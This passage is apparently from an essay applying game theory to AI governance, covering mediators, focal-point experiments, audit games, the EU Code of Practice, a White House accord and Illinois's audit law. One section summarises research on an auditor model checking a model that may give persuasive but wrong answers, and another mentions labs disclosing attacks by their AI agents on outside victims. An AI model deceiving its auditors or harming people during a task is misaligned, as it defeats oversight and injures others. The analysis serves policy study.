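They could also agree to toss a coin and use A on heads and B on tails. Their policies would then always match, and each would average 2.5, more than twice its average in the mixed equilibrium. Nobody has to enforce the result, because once the coin lands heads, a regulator that expects the lab to use A gets 2 by using A and 0 by using B.

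### Correlated equilibrium

The coin toss is a simple example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of policies at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only its own policy. The players are free to ignore this advice. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following its advice whenever it expects the other to follow.

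To write this as a condition, let π(s, t) be the probability that the mediator recommends policy s to the lab and policy t to the regulator. The lab obeys a recommendation s if, for every other policy s′,

Σ π(s, t) u_L(s, t) ≥ Σ π(s, t) u_L(s′, t),

where the sums run over all the regulator's policies t. The regulator's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. Each side of the inequality weighs the regulator's possible policies by how likely they are, given that the lab has received the advice s. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition, and so does any public lottery over Nash equilibria.

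Private advice can achieve more than a public coin in some games. Suppose the lab and the regulator disagree about a release date, and each can insist or yield. If both yield, they compromise and each gets 6. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they go to court and each gets 0. This is a game of Chicken, or Hawk/Dove. It has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In each, one side insists and the other yields. A public coin toss between these equilibria gives each side 4.5 on average.

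Suppose a mediator picks one of three pairs with equal probability: both yield, only the lab insists, or only the regulator insists. A lab advised to yield knows that the regulator is equally likely to yield or insist. Yielding gives the lab 4 on average (half of 6 plus half of 2), and insisting gives it 3.5 (half of 7 plus half of 0), so the lab yields. A lab advised to insist knows that the regulator will yield, so it insists and gets 7 instead of 6. The regulator reasons the same way, and each side averages 5. The scheme depends on secrecy, since a lab that learned that the regulator was about to yield would insist.

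John Duffy and Nick Feltovich tested private recommendations in the game of Chicken in 2010. They found that people followed the recommendations only if these came from a correlated equilibrium, and only if that equilibrium gave them higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria they could reach without it.

A standards body could mediate fairly easily in Game 3. It would have to recommend one standard publicly, so that the lab and the regulator each know the other has heard it. Both would also have to believe that the body did not always favour the same side, or the regular loser would stop agreeing to use it. Instead of tossing a coin, a real standards body can get a similar result by splitting the questions, for example by choosing the lab's format for model evaluations and the regulator's format for incident reports. A dispute like the one about the release date would be harder to mediate,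 because the body would have to give each side confidential advice, keep it from leaking and be known to randomise. That would be an unusual role for a committee that consults in the open.

The obedience condition also implies that no mediator can get the lab to play Open in Game 2. Let a be the probability of recommending Open/Flexible and b the probability of recommending Open/Strict. In Game 1, the lab obeys advice to play Open if 4a ≥ 3a + 2b, that is, if a is at least twice b. A mediator that always recommends Open/Flexible satisfies this. In Game 2, exploiting a lenient regulator gives the lab a payoff of 5, so the condition becomes 4a ≥ 5a + 2b, which holds only if a and b are both zero. The lab therefore ignores advice to play Open, and the regulator, knowing this, ignores advice to play Flexible.

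### Focal points and the law

People often coordinate without a mediator. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked residents of New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not arrange it beforehand. More than half named Grand Central Station, and almost all named noon. Meeting at noon is no better than meeting at 3.40, but noon stands out, and each person expects the other to notice this. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

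Schelling thought a third party could create a focal point. A department store sign that tells shoppers who lose each other to meet at the fountain will probably work, even though the store has no power to punish those who go elsewhere. He made the same claim about situations with some conflict. If the traffic lights fail and a passer-by starts directing cars, drivers will tend to obey, even though each would rather go first. A driver who sees the passer-by wave another car through expects that car to come, and would rather stop than crash.

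McAdams, in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, applied this to legislation. On his theory, people obey laws partly because they fear sanctions and partly because they respect the source, but also because they can infer from a law what others are likely to do. This third effect doesn't depend on sanctions or respect, but it requires a situation with more than one equilibrium, where people's expectations of each other can determine which one they reach.

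McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested whether a mere suggestion could affect behaviour in a game where the players' interests conflict. Ninety-five students played about nine rounds of Hawk/Dove for money, each time with a different anonymous partner. If both players yielded, each got $1. If one insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted got $2 and the other got nothing. If both insisted, each lost $1. In the mixed equilibrium, a player averages 50 cents a round. If both players always followed a random suggestion that one should insist and the other yield, they would average $1 each, but the player told to yield would get nothing in that round.

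The experimenters ran the game in four ways. Some groups got no suggestion, and some watched a spinner point to one of the two equilibria before each round. In the other two versions, a fellow student wrote the suggestion on a blackboard. This leader was chosen either by lottery or for doing well in a quiz about a recent election. The experimenters secretly gave the leaders the same random sequence of suggestions that the spinner produced, and told all the players that they were free to ignore the suggestions.

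Without a suggestion, players chose the action that would have been recommended 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. They chose it 65% of the time when the suggestion came from the spinner, 74% when it came from the lottery winner and 76% when it came from the quiz winner. All three rates differed significantly from the rate in the groups with no suggestion. The difference between the quiz winner and the spinner was also significant, but the difference between the quiz winner and the lottery winner was not. Suggestions to insist and suggestions to yield had about the same effect.

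So pointing at an equilibrium accounts for more than half of the effect, even when everyone can see that the choice was random. But if 76% of people follow the quiz winner and partners decide independently, both partners will follow the winner in only about 58% of pairs.

For Game 1, these rates fall close to the lab's threshold of two-thirds. If a regulator followed a public recommendation 76% of the time, the lab's expected payoff would be 3.04 from Open and 2.76 from Minimal, so it should choose Open. If the regulator followed it 65% of the time, the payoffs would be 2.60 and 2.65, so the lab should choose Minimal. Students playing for a few dollars are not a sound basis for predicting a regulator's behaviour. Still, a recommendation can influence many people without persuading a cautious lab, and the lab's choice could depend on the standing of whoever makes the recommendation.

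### Games in which stating the law has no effect

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) reports two further experiments that replaced the spinner with law in imaginary disputes. In the first, 361 people imagined that someone had stolen their kitten and sold it to a stranger called Morgan, who did not know it was stolen. Each participant chose whether to insist on keeping the cat or give in, while Morgan made the same choice. Half of them read that the law gave the cat to Morgan, but also that neither side could afford to sue and that the police and courts would do nothing.

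The experimenters changed the game by changing one detail of the dispute. In the Hawk/Dove version, if both sides insisted, the cat went to a shelter and might be destroyed. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it went to a responsible owner far away, so insisting was the better choice whatever Morgan did. In the second experiment, 92 law students negotiated over which of two remedies a contract should include, and some read that the law supplied the remedy the other side preferred by default. One version of this negotiation had the structure of Game 3, and the other was a prisoner's dilemma.

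| Dispute | Insisted, no rule stated | Insisted, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, Hawk/Dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, Battle of the Sexes | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

As the theory predicts, stating the law made people significantly more willing to give in when there were two equilibria and had no significant effect when there was one. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The theory's main claim is that the effect is larger when there are two equilibria, and that difference was significant in the contract experiment but not in the cat experiment (p = 0.12). The choices were also hypothetical. A pilot study for the cat dispute may partly explain the weaker result there, since about a fifth of those who read the prisoner's dilemma version ranked the outcomes in a way that made it a coordination game for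 them.

Some participants said they chose based on what they deserved. They insisted on keeping the cat whether or not the law was against them, and even when the cat might be destroyed. A lab or regulator convinced it is in the right may be equally hard to coordinate with.

In all of these coordination games, the law favours one side over the other. In Game 1, however, both sides prefer the same equilibrium but are held back by risk. An experiment by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, which McAdams and Nadler describe in their earlier paper, is more like Game 1. Many groups failed to reach the equilibrium that was best for everyone. The experimenters then announced a 10% chance of a 200-cent penalty for the action that led to the worse equilibrium, and raised the payoff for that action by 20 cents, so its average payoff was unchanged. Significantly more people then chose the better action. McAdams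 and Nadler point out that people who dislike risk would respond to such a penalty anyway, so the announcement may not explain the whole effect.

### Who makes the announcement

A lab could try to create a focal point by saying that it will be Open. But Aumann pointed out in 1990 that if a player wants the other side to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do itself, its promise to cooperate gives the other side no information. The lab in Game 1 is in this position. Even if it intends to play Minimal, it gets 3 when the regulator is Flexible and 2 when the regulator is Strict, so it has a reason to promise openness whatever it plans to do.

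The regulator's promise to be Flexible is more believable. If it intends to play Strict, it gets 2 whatever the lab does, so it gains nothing by misleading the lab into being Open. With these payoffs, a regulator that announces it will be Flexible probably means it. This would change if strict inspectors could benefit from what an unsuspecting lab gave them, as many labs fear.

A useful announcement for Game 1 would therefore cover both policies, though the regulator's policy matters more to the announcement's credibility. McAdams and Nadler's later paper adds that the announcement must be public, be clear enough for everyone to read it the same way, and not conflict with an established practice.

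### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models meets several of these conditions. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write down how they will assess and limit severe risks, and to report to the AI Office on each covered model. Together with the Commission's promises of less paperwork and possible leniency over fines, these commitments amount to a public description of both halves of Open/Flexible.

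The code is more than an announcement, though, because the promise about fines changes the payoffs. The AI Act's duties also bind companies whether or not they sign, so if signatories behave well, it will be hard to say how much is due to coordination. Participation is also mixed, since Meta stayed out and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Early enforcement partly fits the description. One set of the AI Office's first formal requests went to companies that had not engaged with it, as would happen if a regulator reserved Strict for labs that play Minimal. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are signatories, also received formal requests after disclosing their agents' attacks, and they may face proceedings.

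The Commission could hardly have ignored attacks on outside victims. Other labs will still read the case as a precedent, and precedents are also focal points. If they conclude that a signatory that reports a serious incident will be treated the same as a company that never engaged, their confidence in Flexible may fall below two-thirds. The code would then stop working for them, even though its text had not changed.

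### The White House accord

The United States chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Several technology leaders, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

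Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. The companies said they would meet regularly to work out standards.

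A signing ceremony with the president is a very public announcement, and each signatory knows that the other five have made the same promises. The accord's content is less suited to selecting an equilibrium. It covers what the labs will do but includes no matching promise of leniency from the government, which would be the more credible half of the announcement. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a lab could carry out every step and still be playing Minimal towards the government.

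Without a common method, the problem of Game 3 remains unsolved. If six companies use six different auditors, their results may not be comparable, even if everyone acts in good faith. Each company presumably wants the eventual standard to resemble its own tests.

On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they will aim for their board committees to have met to review compliance. Shared deadlines are good focal points because anyone can tell whether a company has met them, but two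 months after the signing the companies had jointly produced only a timetable.

Whether the accord can lead to cooperation depends on which game the labs are playing. In Game 1, a clearer version that included the government's side could be enough, because a lab that expects leniency wants to be open. In Game 2, no wording will produce cooperation. It is impossible to tell from the six signatures which game the labs are in, because a lab in Game 2 would also be glad to sign. It would get 5 if its signature persuaded the government to be Flexible.

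One experiment gives some reason for optimism about rules that people choose for themselves. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, whose work McAdams and Nadler also describe, had groups of three decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Keeping the money always paid more. Groups that voted for a penalty too small to change this contributed three times as much as groups with no penalty or with the same penalty imposed from outside. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some participants wanted to contribute as long as others did, which would make their situation something like Game 1. Participants could then learn from the vote that they would not be contributing alone. Some labs may also be willing to comply as long as others do, and six signatures might reassure them that others will.

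If a lab really is in Game 2, Open/Flexible can be an equilibrium only if the payoffs change. The lab gets 5 from exploiting a lenient government and 4 from dealing openly, so the penalty for breaking the accord would have to be at least 1. An auditor could impose such a penalty if its findings reached customers, insurers or the government, but the accord requires only that they reach the board.

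## Audits, penalties and the rate of violations

A penalty deters a lab only if the lab expects someone to check on it. Checking costs money, so a regulator that believes its penalties are working will be tempted to check less. The audit game (Game 4) models this problem. The lab chooses whether to comply with a rule and the regulator chooses whether to audit, each without seeing the other's choice.

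| Game 4 | Regulator: audit | Regulator: no audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lab: comply | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Lab: violate | −f, −c | g, −h |

The lab gets 0 for complying. It gains g from an unaudited violation, perhaps by saving a few weeks of testing. An audited violation costs it f, which covers any fine, lost customers and the expense of fixing the problem. The regulator pays c for each audit and loses h from an unaudited violation. An audit always finds any violation and prevents the harm. All four amounts are positive, and c is smaller than h, since otherwise no audit would be worth its cost.

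### The equilibrium of the audit game

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the lab complies and the regulator audits, the regulator would rather stop auditing and save the cost. The lab would then rather violate. If it does, the regulator would rather audit again, and the lab would rather go back to complying.

The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. Let a be the probability of an audit and v the probability of a violation.

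- Violating gives the lab (1 − a)g − af on average, and complying gives it 0. These are equal when a = g/(g + f).
- Auditing costs the regulator c, and not auditing costs it vh on average. These are equal when v = c/h.

Each side's payoffs determine how often the other side audits or commits a violation, so the penalty f affects the audit rate but not the violation rate. The violation rate depends only on what audits cost the regulator and how much it minds missing a violation.

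Take g = 2, f = 8, c = 1 and h = 10 as a starting point.

| Case | Audit rate | Violation rate | Violations that escape audit | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 8% | 1 |
| Penalty f raised to 18 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 1 |
| Audit cost c halved | 20% | 5% | 4% | 0.5 |

Under the heavier penalty, the regulator spends 0.1 less on audits but loses 0.1 more from undetected violations, so its total loss is unchanged. Cheaper audits halve both the violation rate and the regulator's loss. The violation rate would also fall to 5% if h doubled, for example because ministers began to blame the regulator more severely for the violations it missed.

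Game 4 is not zero-sum, because both sides do better when the lab complies without an audit than when an audit catches it violating. But the game has only one equilibrium, so, as in Game 2, the lab and the regulator have no choice between equilibria. They cannot settle on compliance without audits, because a lab that was sure it would not be audited would violate.

### Tsebelis's claim

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) compared a person without an umbrella deciding whether to go out with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out, but the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how many people speed, because the police respond to drivers. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent in this kind of game as if, like the weather, they didn't respond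 to what others do.

Tsebelis thought the economics of crime rested on this fallacy. In Gary Becker's influential 1968 theory, a potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty and the chance of being caught. If that chance stays the same, a heavier penalty means less crime. Tsebelis replied that the effect lasts only until the police notice fewer offenders and patrol less. Drivers then return to speeding as often as before.

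The same argument applies to rewards for good behaviour. If a government paid the lab in Game 4 a subsidy of 1 for complying, whether or not an audit took place, the audit rate would fall from 20% to 10% but the violation rate would stay at 10%. Tsebelis extended the claim to regulated industries and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

Tsebelis offered little empirical support for his theory. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime, and he called this support indirect. The review's finding is consistent with his theory, but also with a deterrent effect that researchers had failed to measure.

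One of his theorems is also too strong. He states that a two-player game with no equilibrium in pure strategies (ones that don't randomise) has exactly one in mixed strategies. But if the regulator in Game 4 had two equally good audit teams, their audit rates would have to add up to 20%, and the regulator could divide the work between them in any proportion, so there would be infinitely many equilibria. This doesn't matter here, because the lab's payoffs don't depend on which team audits it.

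### When heavier penalties reduce violations

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected in 1990 that a game between two players who meet once is too simple a model of crime and punishment. Police forces and regulators deal with many people, often repeatedly. A lab that expects to face the same regulator next year has to consider more than what it would gain from a violation today.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accepted Tsebelis's criticism of decision theory but found that his claim about penalties holds only in some cases, depending on how a player's position is linked to other players' positions.

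One such link is the revenue from fines. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, point out that a tax authority collects the fines evaders pay, so a heavier fine makes audits more profitable and evasion riskier. In the tax game they analyse, an evader who owes T and gets caught pays T plus a fine of dT, and an audit costs c. The probability of evasion is c/(T(1 + d)), which falls as the fine rises.

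If the regulator in Game 4 likewise keeps all of f, the violation rate becomes c/(h + f), which is 5.6% when f is 8 and 3.6% when f is 18. Much of what a lab loses when an audit finds a violation, such as its customers' trust, brings the regulator no income, so Chiarini and Marzano's claim that the payoffs in a crime game can never be independent is too strong.

A harsher penalty can also raise the violation rate by making it less attractive for the regulator to catch violators. Chiarini and Marzano note that a harsher penalty calls for more cautious prosecution. If a heavy fine leads to a lawsuit that costs the regulator 2 whenever an audit finds a violation, the violation rate rises from 10% to 1/(10 − 2), or 12.5%.

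Tsebelis's result also relies on every audit costing the same. For a small agency, each further audit may cost more as it runs out of experienced staff. Suppose that when the audit rate is a, the next audit costs 5a. The regulator adds audits until the next one costs as much as the harm it is expected to avert, which is 10v, so v = a/2. With f at 8, the audit rate is 20% and the violation rate 10%, as before. With f at 18, the audit rate falls to 10% and the violation rate to 5%. The heavier penalty now reduces violations because the regulator does fewer audits, which makes the next one cheaper and therefore worth doing at a lower violation rate.

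A fixed limit on staff can matter even more. If the regulator can audit at most 10% of the time and the fine f is 8, the lab gains 1 on average by violating, so it always does. If f rises to 28, an audit rate of 6.7% is enough to make the lab indifferent. That rate is within the regulator's limit, so violations fall from 100% to 10%. The EU's understaffed AI Office may well be in this position, and if so, large fines would make up for some of the audits it can't carry out.

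### Mixed strategies as private information

A lab's managers probably would not decide at random whether to hide an incident. Chiarini and Marzano add that the players have no reason to keep to the required probabilities. For example, if the lab violates 10% of the time, the regulator loses 1 on average whether it audits always, never or one time in five.

John Harsanyi offered a different interpretation in 1973. Each player has private information about its own payoffs and always takes the better action given that information, so its behaviour looks random only to the other player.

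For example, suppose that the lab's gain from a violation is between 1.9 and 2.1 and the cost of an audit is between 0.95 and 1.05, with all values equally likely. Each side knows only its own figure. In equilibrium, the lab violates if its gain is above about 2.08, and the regulator audits if its cost is below about 0.97. The lab therefore violates 9.7% of the time and the regulator audits 20.6% of the time, close to the 10% and 20% of Game 4. As these ranges narrow, the rates approach those of Game 4.

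This makes the equilibrium more plausible, but tougher penalties still do little to reduce violations. In the example, raising f to 18 lowers the violation rate only from 9.7% to 9.6%. Chiarini and Marzano do conclude that tougher penalties deter tax evasion if the government can enforce them, and they think Italy's experience shows that this condition is essential. Their strongest reason for expecting penalties to deter evasion is still that the tax authority collects the fine.

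It is less clear whether players would find this equilibrium by trial and error. Tsebelis argued that they would, even if they only switched to whichever strategy had recently worked better. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar game to training AI models and reaches a less reassuring conclusion. One model answers questions and may give a persuasive but wrong answer, while another decides whether to audit it. As in Game 4, the first model's rate of good behaviour in equilibrium depends only on the auditor's rewards, and stronger penalties lead to less auditing.

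But models that adjust gradually do not in general settle at this equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the rewards during training to keep the models near a better outcome. In programming tests with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations. A legislature can't revise its penalties nearly as often, so a real regulator and the labs it oversees might alternate between lax and strict behaviour instead of settling at steady rates.

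### Experiments on punishment and bonuses

Experiments suggest that punishment deters more than Tsebelis argued. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Heiko Rauhut put people in the roles of potential offenders and inspectors and varied the severity of punishment. When punishment was heavier, inspectors inspected less, as Tsebelis predicted. Offenders also offended less, contrary to his prediction.

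A plausible explanation is that people respond to a threat against themselves more readily than they work out how it will change someone else's behavior. An offender facing a heavier penalty becomes more careful, without reasoning that inspectors will now inspect less often. If labs behave this way, heavier penalties will reduce violations as long as the labs don't notice and exploit the drop in audits.

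Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines with bonuses in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). Standard theory makes the odd prediction that, in their game, fines reduce violations but bonuses for compliance increase them. To see why, suppose that the regulator in Game 4 has to pay a bonus of 1 to any lab that it audits and finds complying. Auditing a careful lab now costs the regulator twice as much, so it is more reluctant to audit, and the violation rate rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. A fine paid to the regulator has the opposite effect.

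Fines deterred violations in the experiment, but bonuses affected compliance much less than the theory predicted. People may feel some obligation towards an inspector who rewards them, and so be less inclined to take advantage of the inspector's reluctance to inspect.

A lab with a legal department may calculate more dispassionately than people in an experiment. But it will face far fewer audits than they play rounds, so it will have less chance to learn how its regulator responds. The experiments give some reason to expect heavier penalties to help, but no reason to assume that regulators will keep auditing at the old rate once the penalties are in place.

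### Checking that AI companies delete data

In Game 4 the lab either complies or doesn't. Many rules can be followed to different degrees, and an auditor can then choose how thoroughly to check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models such a case. EU and Chinese law give people a right to have their personal data deleted, but a model trained on the data may retain traces of it after the company has erased its files. Machine unlearning techniques are meant to remove those traces without retraining the model from scratch. They tend to make the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to apply them badly.

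The players are an auditor and an AI operator, a company that provides or uses a model. The operator chooses how much influence the deleted data may keep on the model, measured by ε. An ε of 0 means complete deletion, and an infinite ε means ignoring the deletion requests. Deletion lowers the model's accuracy by an amount proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people have asked the company to delete. The loss therefore grows quickly with the number of requests and shrinks as deletion becomes less thorough.

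The auditor chooses how many tests, m, to run, each costing c. The tests are statistical and can miss a trace of influence, but the operator fails if any test finds one. The probability of failing is 1 − e^(−mε), which rises with m and with ε, the amount of influence left in the model. An operator that fails pays a fine f and must carry out the deletion to a minimum standard.

Neither side sees the other's choice. The auditor cares about privacy as well as money, but an operator that can't see the number of tests can't respond to it. The auditor therefore chooses m to maximise fines minus costs, which gives

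m = (1/ε) ln(fε/c)

if ε is greater than c/f, and no tests otherwise. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the auditor always carries out some tests and the operator never ignores the requests entirely.

Their main result is that the auditor may do best by testing less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough deletion more costly, so the operator deletes less thoroughly, which makes the remaining traces easier to find. Suppose the fine is 20 and a test costs 1. If ε is 0.1, the auditor does best with about 7 tests and catches the operator half the time. If ε is 0.5, it needs fewer than 5 tests and catches the operator 90% of the time. Fewer tests can therefore accompany worse compliance, and don't show that the auditor has become more lenient.

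The auditor runs fewer tests as requests increase only when fines and the volume of requests are both high. In simulations with a fine of 20, the number of tests began to fall once requests covered about 4.5% of the training data. With a fine of 30, it began to fall at about 3.7%. When fines are low, the auditor tests more as requests increase.

Heavier fines improve deletion in this model, but in the simulations most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a test. The effect of fines contradicts Tsebelis's rule because the auditor counts the fine as income, which is the reason Chiarini and Marzano gave. Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor always does better if it announces the number of tests in advance.

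The practical evidence is weak. Lin and colleagues calibrated their simulations on a model that recognises handwritten digits and has 7,850 parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. They also suggest that the theory fits a contrast between the EU, where some countries have increased audits, and China, where rules introduced in 2025 call for fewer. But the comparison relies on an expected rise in Chinese deletion requests, and many other differences between the two systems could explain the contrast.

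### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. Its law, SB 315, otherwise broadly follows those of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state House 110–0 and the state Senate 52–5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

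Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's requirements for the framework and related reports.

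In terms of Game 4, the law sets the audit rate at 100%, so the regulator can't respond to heavier penalties by auditing less often. If every audit found every violation, as Game 4 assumes, the lab would always comply.

Real audits miss some violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses an inspection game in which an inspector catches a violator only with probability λ. Making the same change to Game 4 gives a violation rate of c/(λh) and an audit rate of g/(λ(g + f)). If an audit catches a violation only half the time, both rates double, to 20% for violations and 40% for audits. The violation rate in this game therefore depends on how reliably audits detect violations, but not on the size of the penalty.

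When audits follow a fixed schedule, the auditor still chooses how thorough each one is. Suppose it can do a routine audit or a thorough one, which costs 1 more and finds every violation. If routine audits find nothing, this is Game 4 with "thorough" in place of "audit" and "routine" in place of "no audit". The auditor would be thorough 20% of the time, and the lab would violate 10% of the time.

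If routine audits find more than one violation in five, however, the lab does best to comply even when it expects no more thorough audit. The threshold is g/(g + f), so raising f from 8 to 18 lowers it to one in ten. A fixed schedule of routine audits therefore restores some of the deterrent effect that Tsebelis argued penalties lack, because raising the penalty doesn't lower the chance of detection. But this depends on the auditor maintaining the quality of its routine audits.

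Several provisions of the act could affect this quality. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and describe its methods and the information it reviewed. But the company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, although the act bars it from making payment depend on the result.

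It is less clear which standards apply. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, CBS News reported. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the work. Even if he is right, these firms can disagree about what a routine audit should include, and a lab can't easily tell in advance whether its auditor will catch one in five violations or one in twenty.

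The fines are small for the companies covered by the act. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, while even the smallest of these companies earns more than $1.3 million a day. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding a violation and the state then always imposes the maximum, a first fine deters only violations worth less than $1 million to the company. If the chance is 90%, the threshold rises to $9 million. A few weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $9 million.

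Most of f would therefore have to come from publicity. The company must publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A lab could lose customers if the report found that it had broken its own safety rules, but redactions might make the finding hard to understand.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so that office must still decide whether to do so. The law probably helps most by lowering the regulator's costs. The lab pays for the investigation, and the attorney general starts with a report that describes any material failure to comply. In Game 4, lowering the regulator's cost, c, reduces violations whatever the size of the penalty. The fines also go into a fund for the attorney general's projects, which gives the office another reason to sue, though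 $1 million may not cover much of the cost of a lawsuit against a large AI company.

Each lab also writes the framework it must follow. The act lists the subjects a framework has to cover, such as how the lab tests for dangerous capabilities and secures its models, but leaves most of the thresholds and safeguards to the lab. A lab that finds its own rules too burdensome can weaken them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even a thorough auditor might then find the lab fully compliant.

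## Committing to a policy first

When Illinois wrote annual audits into law, it fixed the audit rate before any lab had to decide how to respond. In Game 4, neither side sees the other's choice. A player that can fix its policy first, show it to the other side and rule out changing it later often does better than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it and chooses its best response. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm sets its output before another. Zhang and colleagues argue that this model describes AI governance better than one with simultaneous choices, because regulators and AI firms have different roles and act in sequence.

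### The leader's advantage

Suppose the regulator leads. For each policy t that it could announce, including mixed ones, let B(t) be the set of the lab's best responses. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a policy t\* and a response s\* in B(t\*) such that

u_R(s\*, t\*) ≥ u_R(s, t) for every policy t and every response s in B(t).

The word "strong" refers to the assumption that, if several responses are equally good for the lab, the lab picks the one the regulator likes best.

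Under that assumption, the regulator, as leader, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it can announce the policy it uses in that equilibrium. The lab's equilibrium policy is one of its best responses to this announcement, so the lab will choose either that policy or another that the regulator likes at least as much. Korzhyk and colleagues credit this observation to von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), which also compares the leader's payoffs with those in correlated equilibria.

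A leader that commits first does at least as well as it would in any correlated equilibrium. Of the pieces of advice the follower might receive in that equilibrium, at least one goes with the leader's highest average payoff. The leader can commit to the mixture of its own policies that accompanies this advice. The follower was willing to obey the advice when it expected that mixture, so it is still willing when the leader commits to it.

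In the dispute over a release date, for example, each side got 5 when a mediator advised them privately. If the lab instead commits to insisting, it gets 7 and the regulator gets only 2, because the regulator would rather yield than go to court and get 0. Commitment doesn't always hurt the follower. In Game 3, a regulator that commits to standard B gets 3 and the lab gets 2, while each side gets only 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium.

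A leader can even gain by using a policy that is strictly dominated. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower: c | Follower: d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader: b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from a than from b. If both choose at once, the only equilibrium is therefore a/c, and each gets 1. But if the leader commits to playing a half the time and b half the time, the follower gets 0.5 from either response. If the follower picks d, the leader gets 2.5.

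The result depends on how the follower breaks the tie, since the leader would get only 0.5 if the follower picked c. The leader can protect itself by playing b 51% of the time, so that the follower strictly prefers d and the leader still gets 2.49. The assumption about ties therefore usually makes little difference to the leader's payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, found that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in generic games, those without coincidences among the payoffs.

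The exceptions are games in which no adjustment can break the tie. If the lab didn't care at all whether it was Open or Minimal, a slight change in the regulator's policy could not make it prefer Open. The regulator might then get much less than in the best Nash equilibrium.

### Committing in Games 1 and 2

In Game 1, a regulator that commits to Flexible gets the cooperative outcome. The lab then gets 4 from Open and 3 from Minimal, so it strictly prefers Open, and each side gets 4. The regulator couldn't do better by committing to a mixed strategy, since 4 is its highest payoff in the table. The lab no longer has a reason to play the guarded equilibrium, because it doesn't have to guess what the regulator will do.

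The lab doesn't have to be certain that the commitment will hold, but it must still be more than two-thirds sure.

Commitment doesn't help the regulator in Game 2. Suppose it commits to Flexible with probability q and Strict otherwise. The lab expects 4q from Open and 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2 from Minimal. Open would be at least as good only if q were 2 or more, which is impossible for a probability. The lab therefore chooses Minimal whatever q the regulator commits to, and the regulator's best commitment is Strict, which leaves both sides with 2, as before. Commitment solves the problem of mismatched expectations, but the lab still gains by exploiting a lenient regulator.

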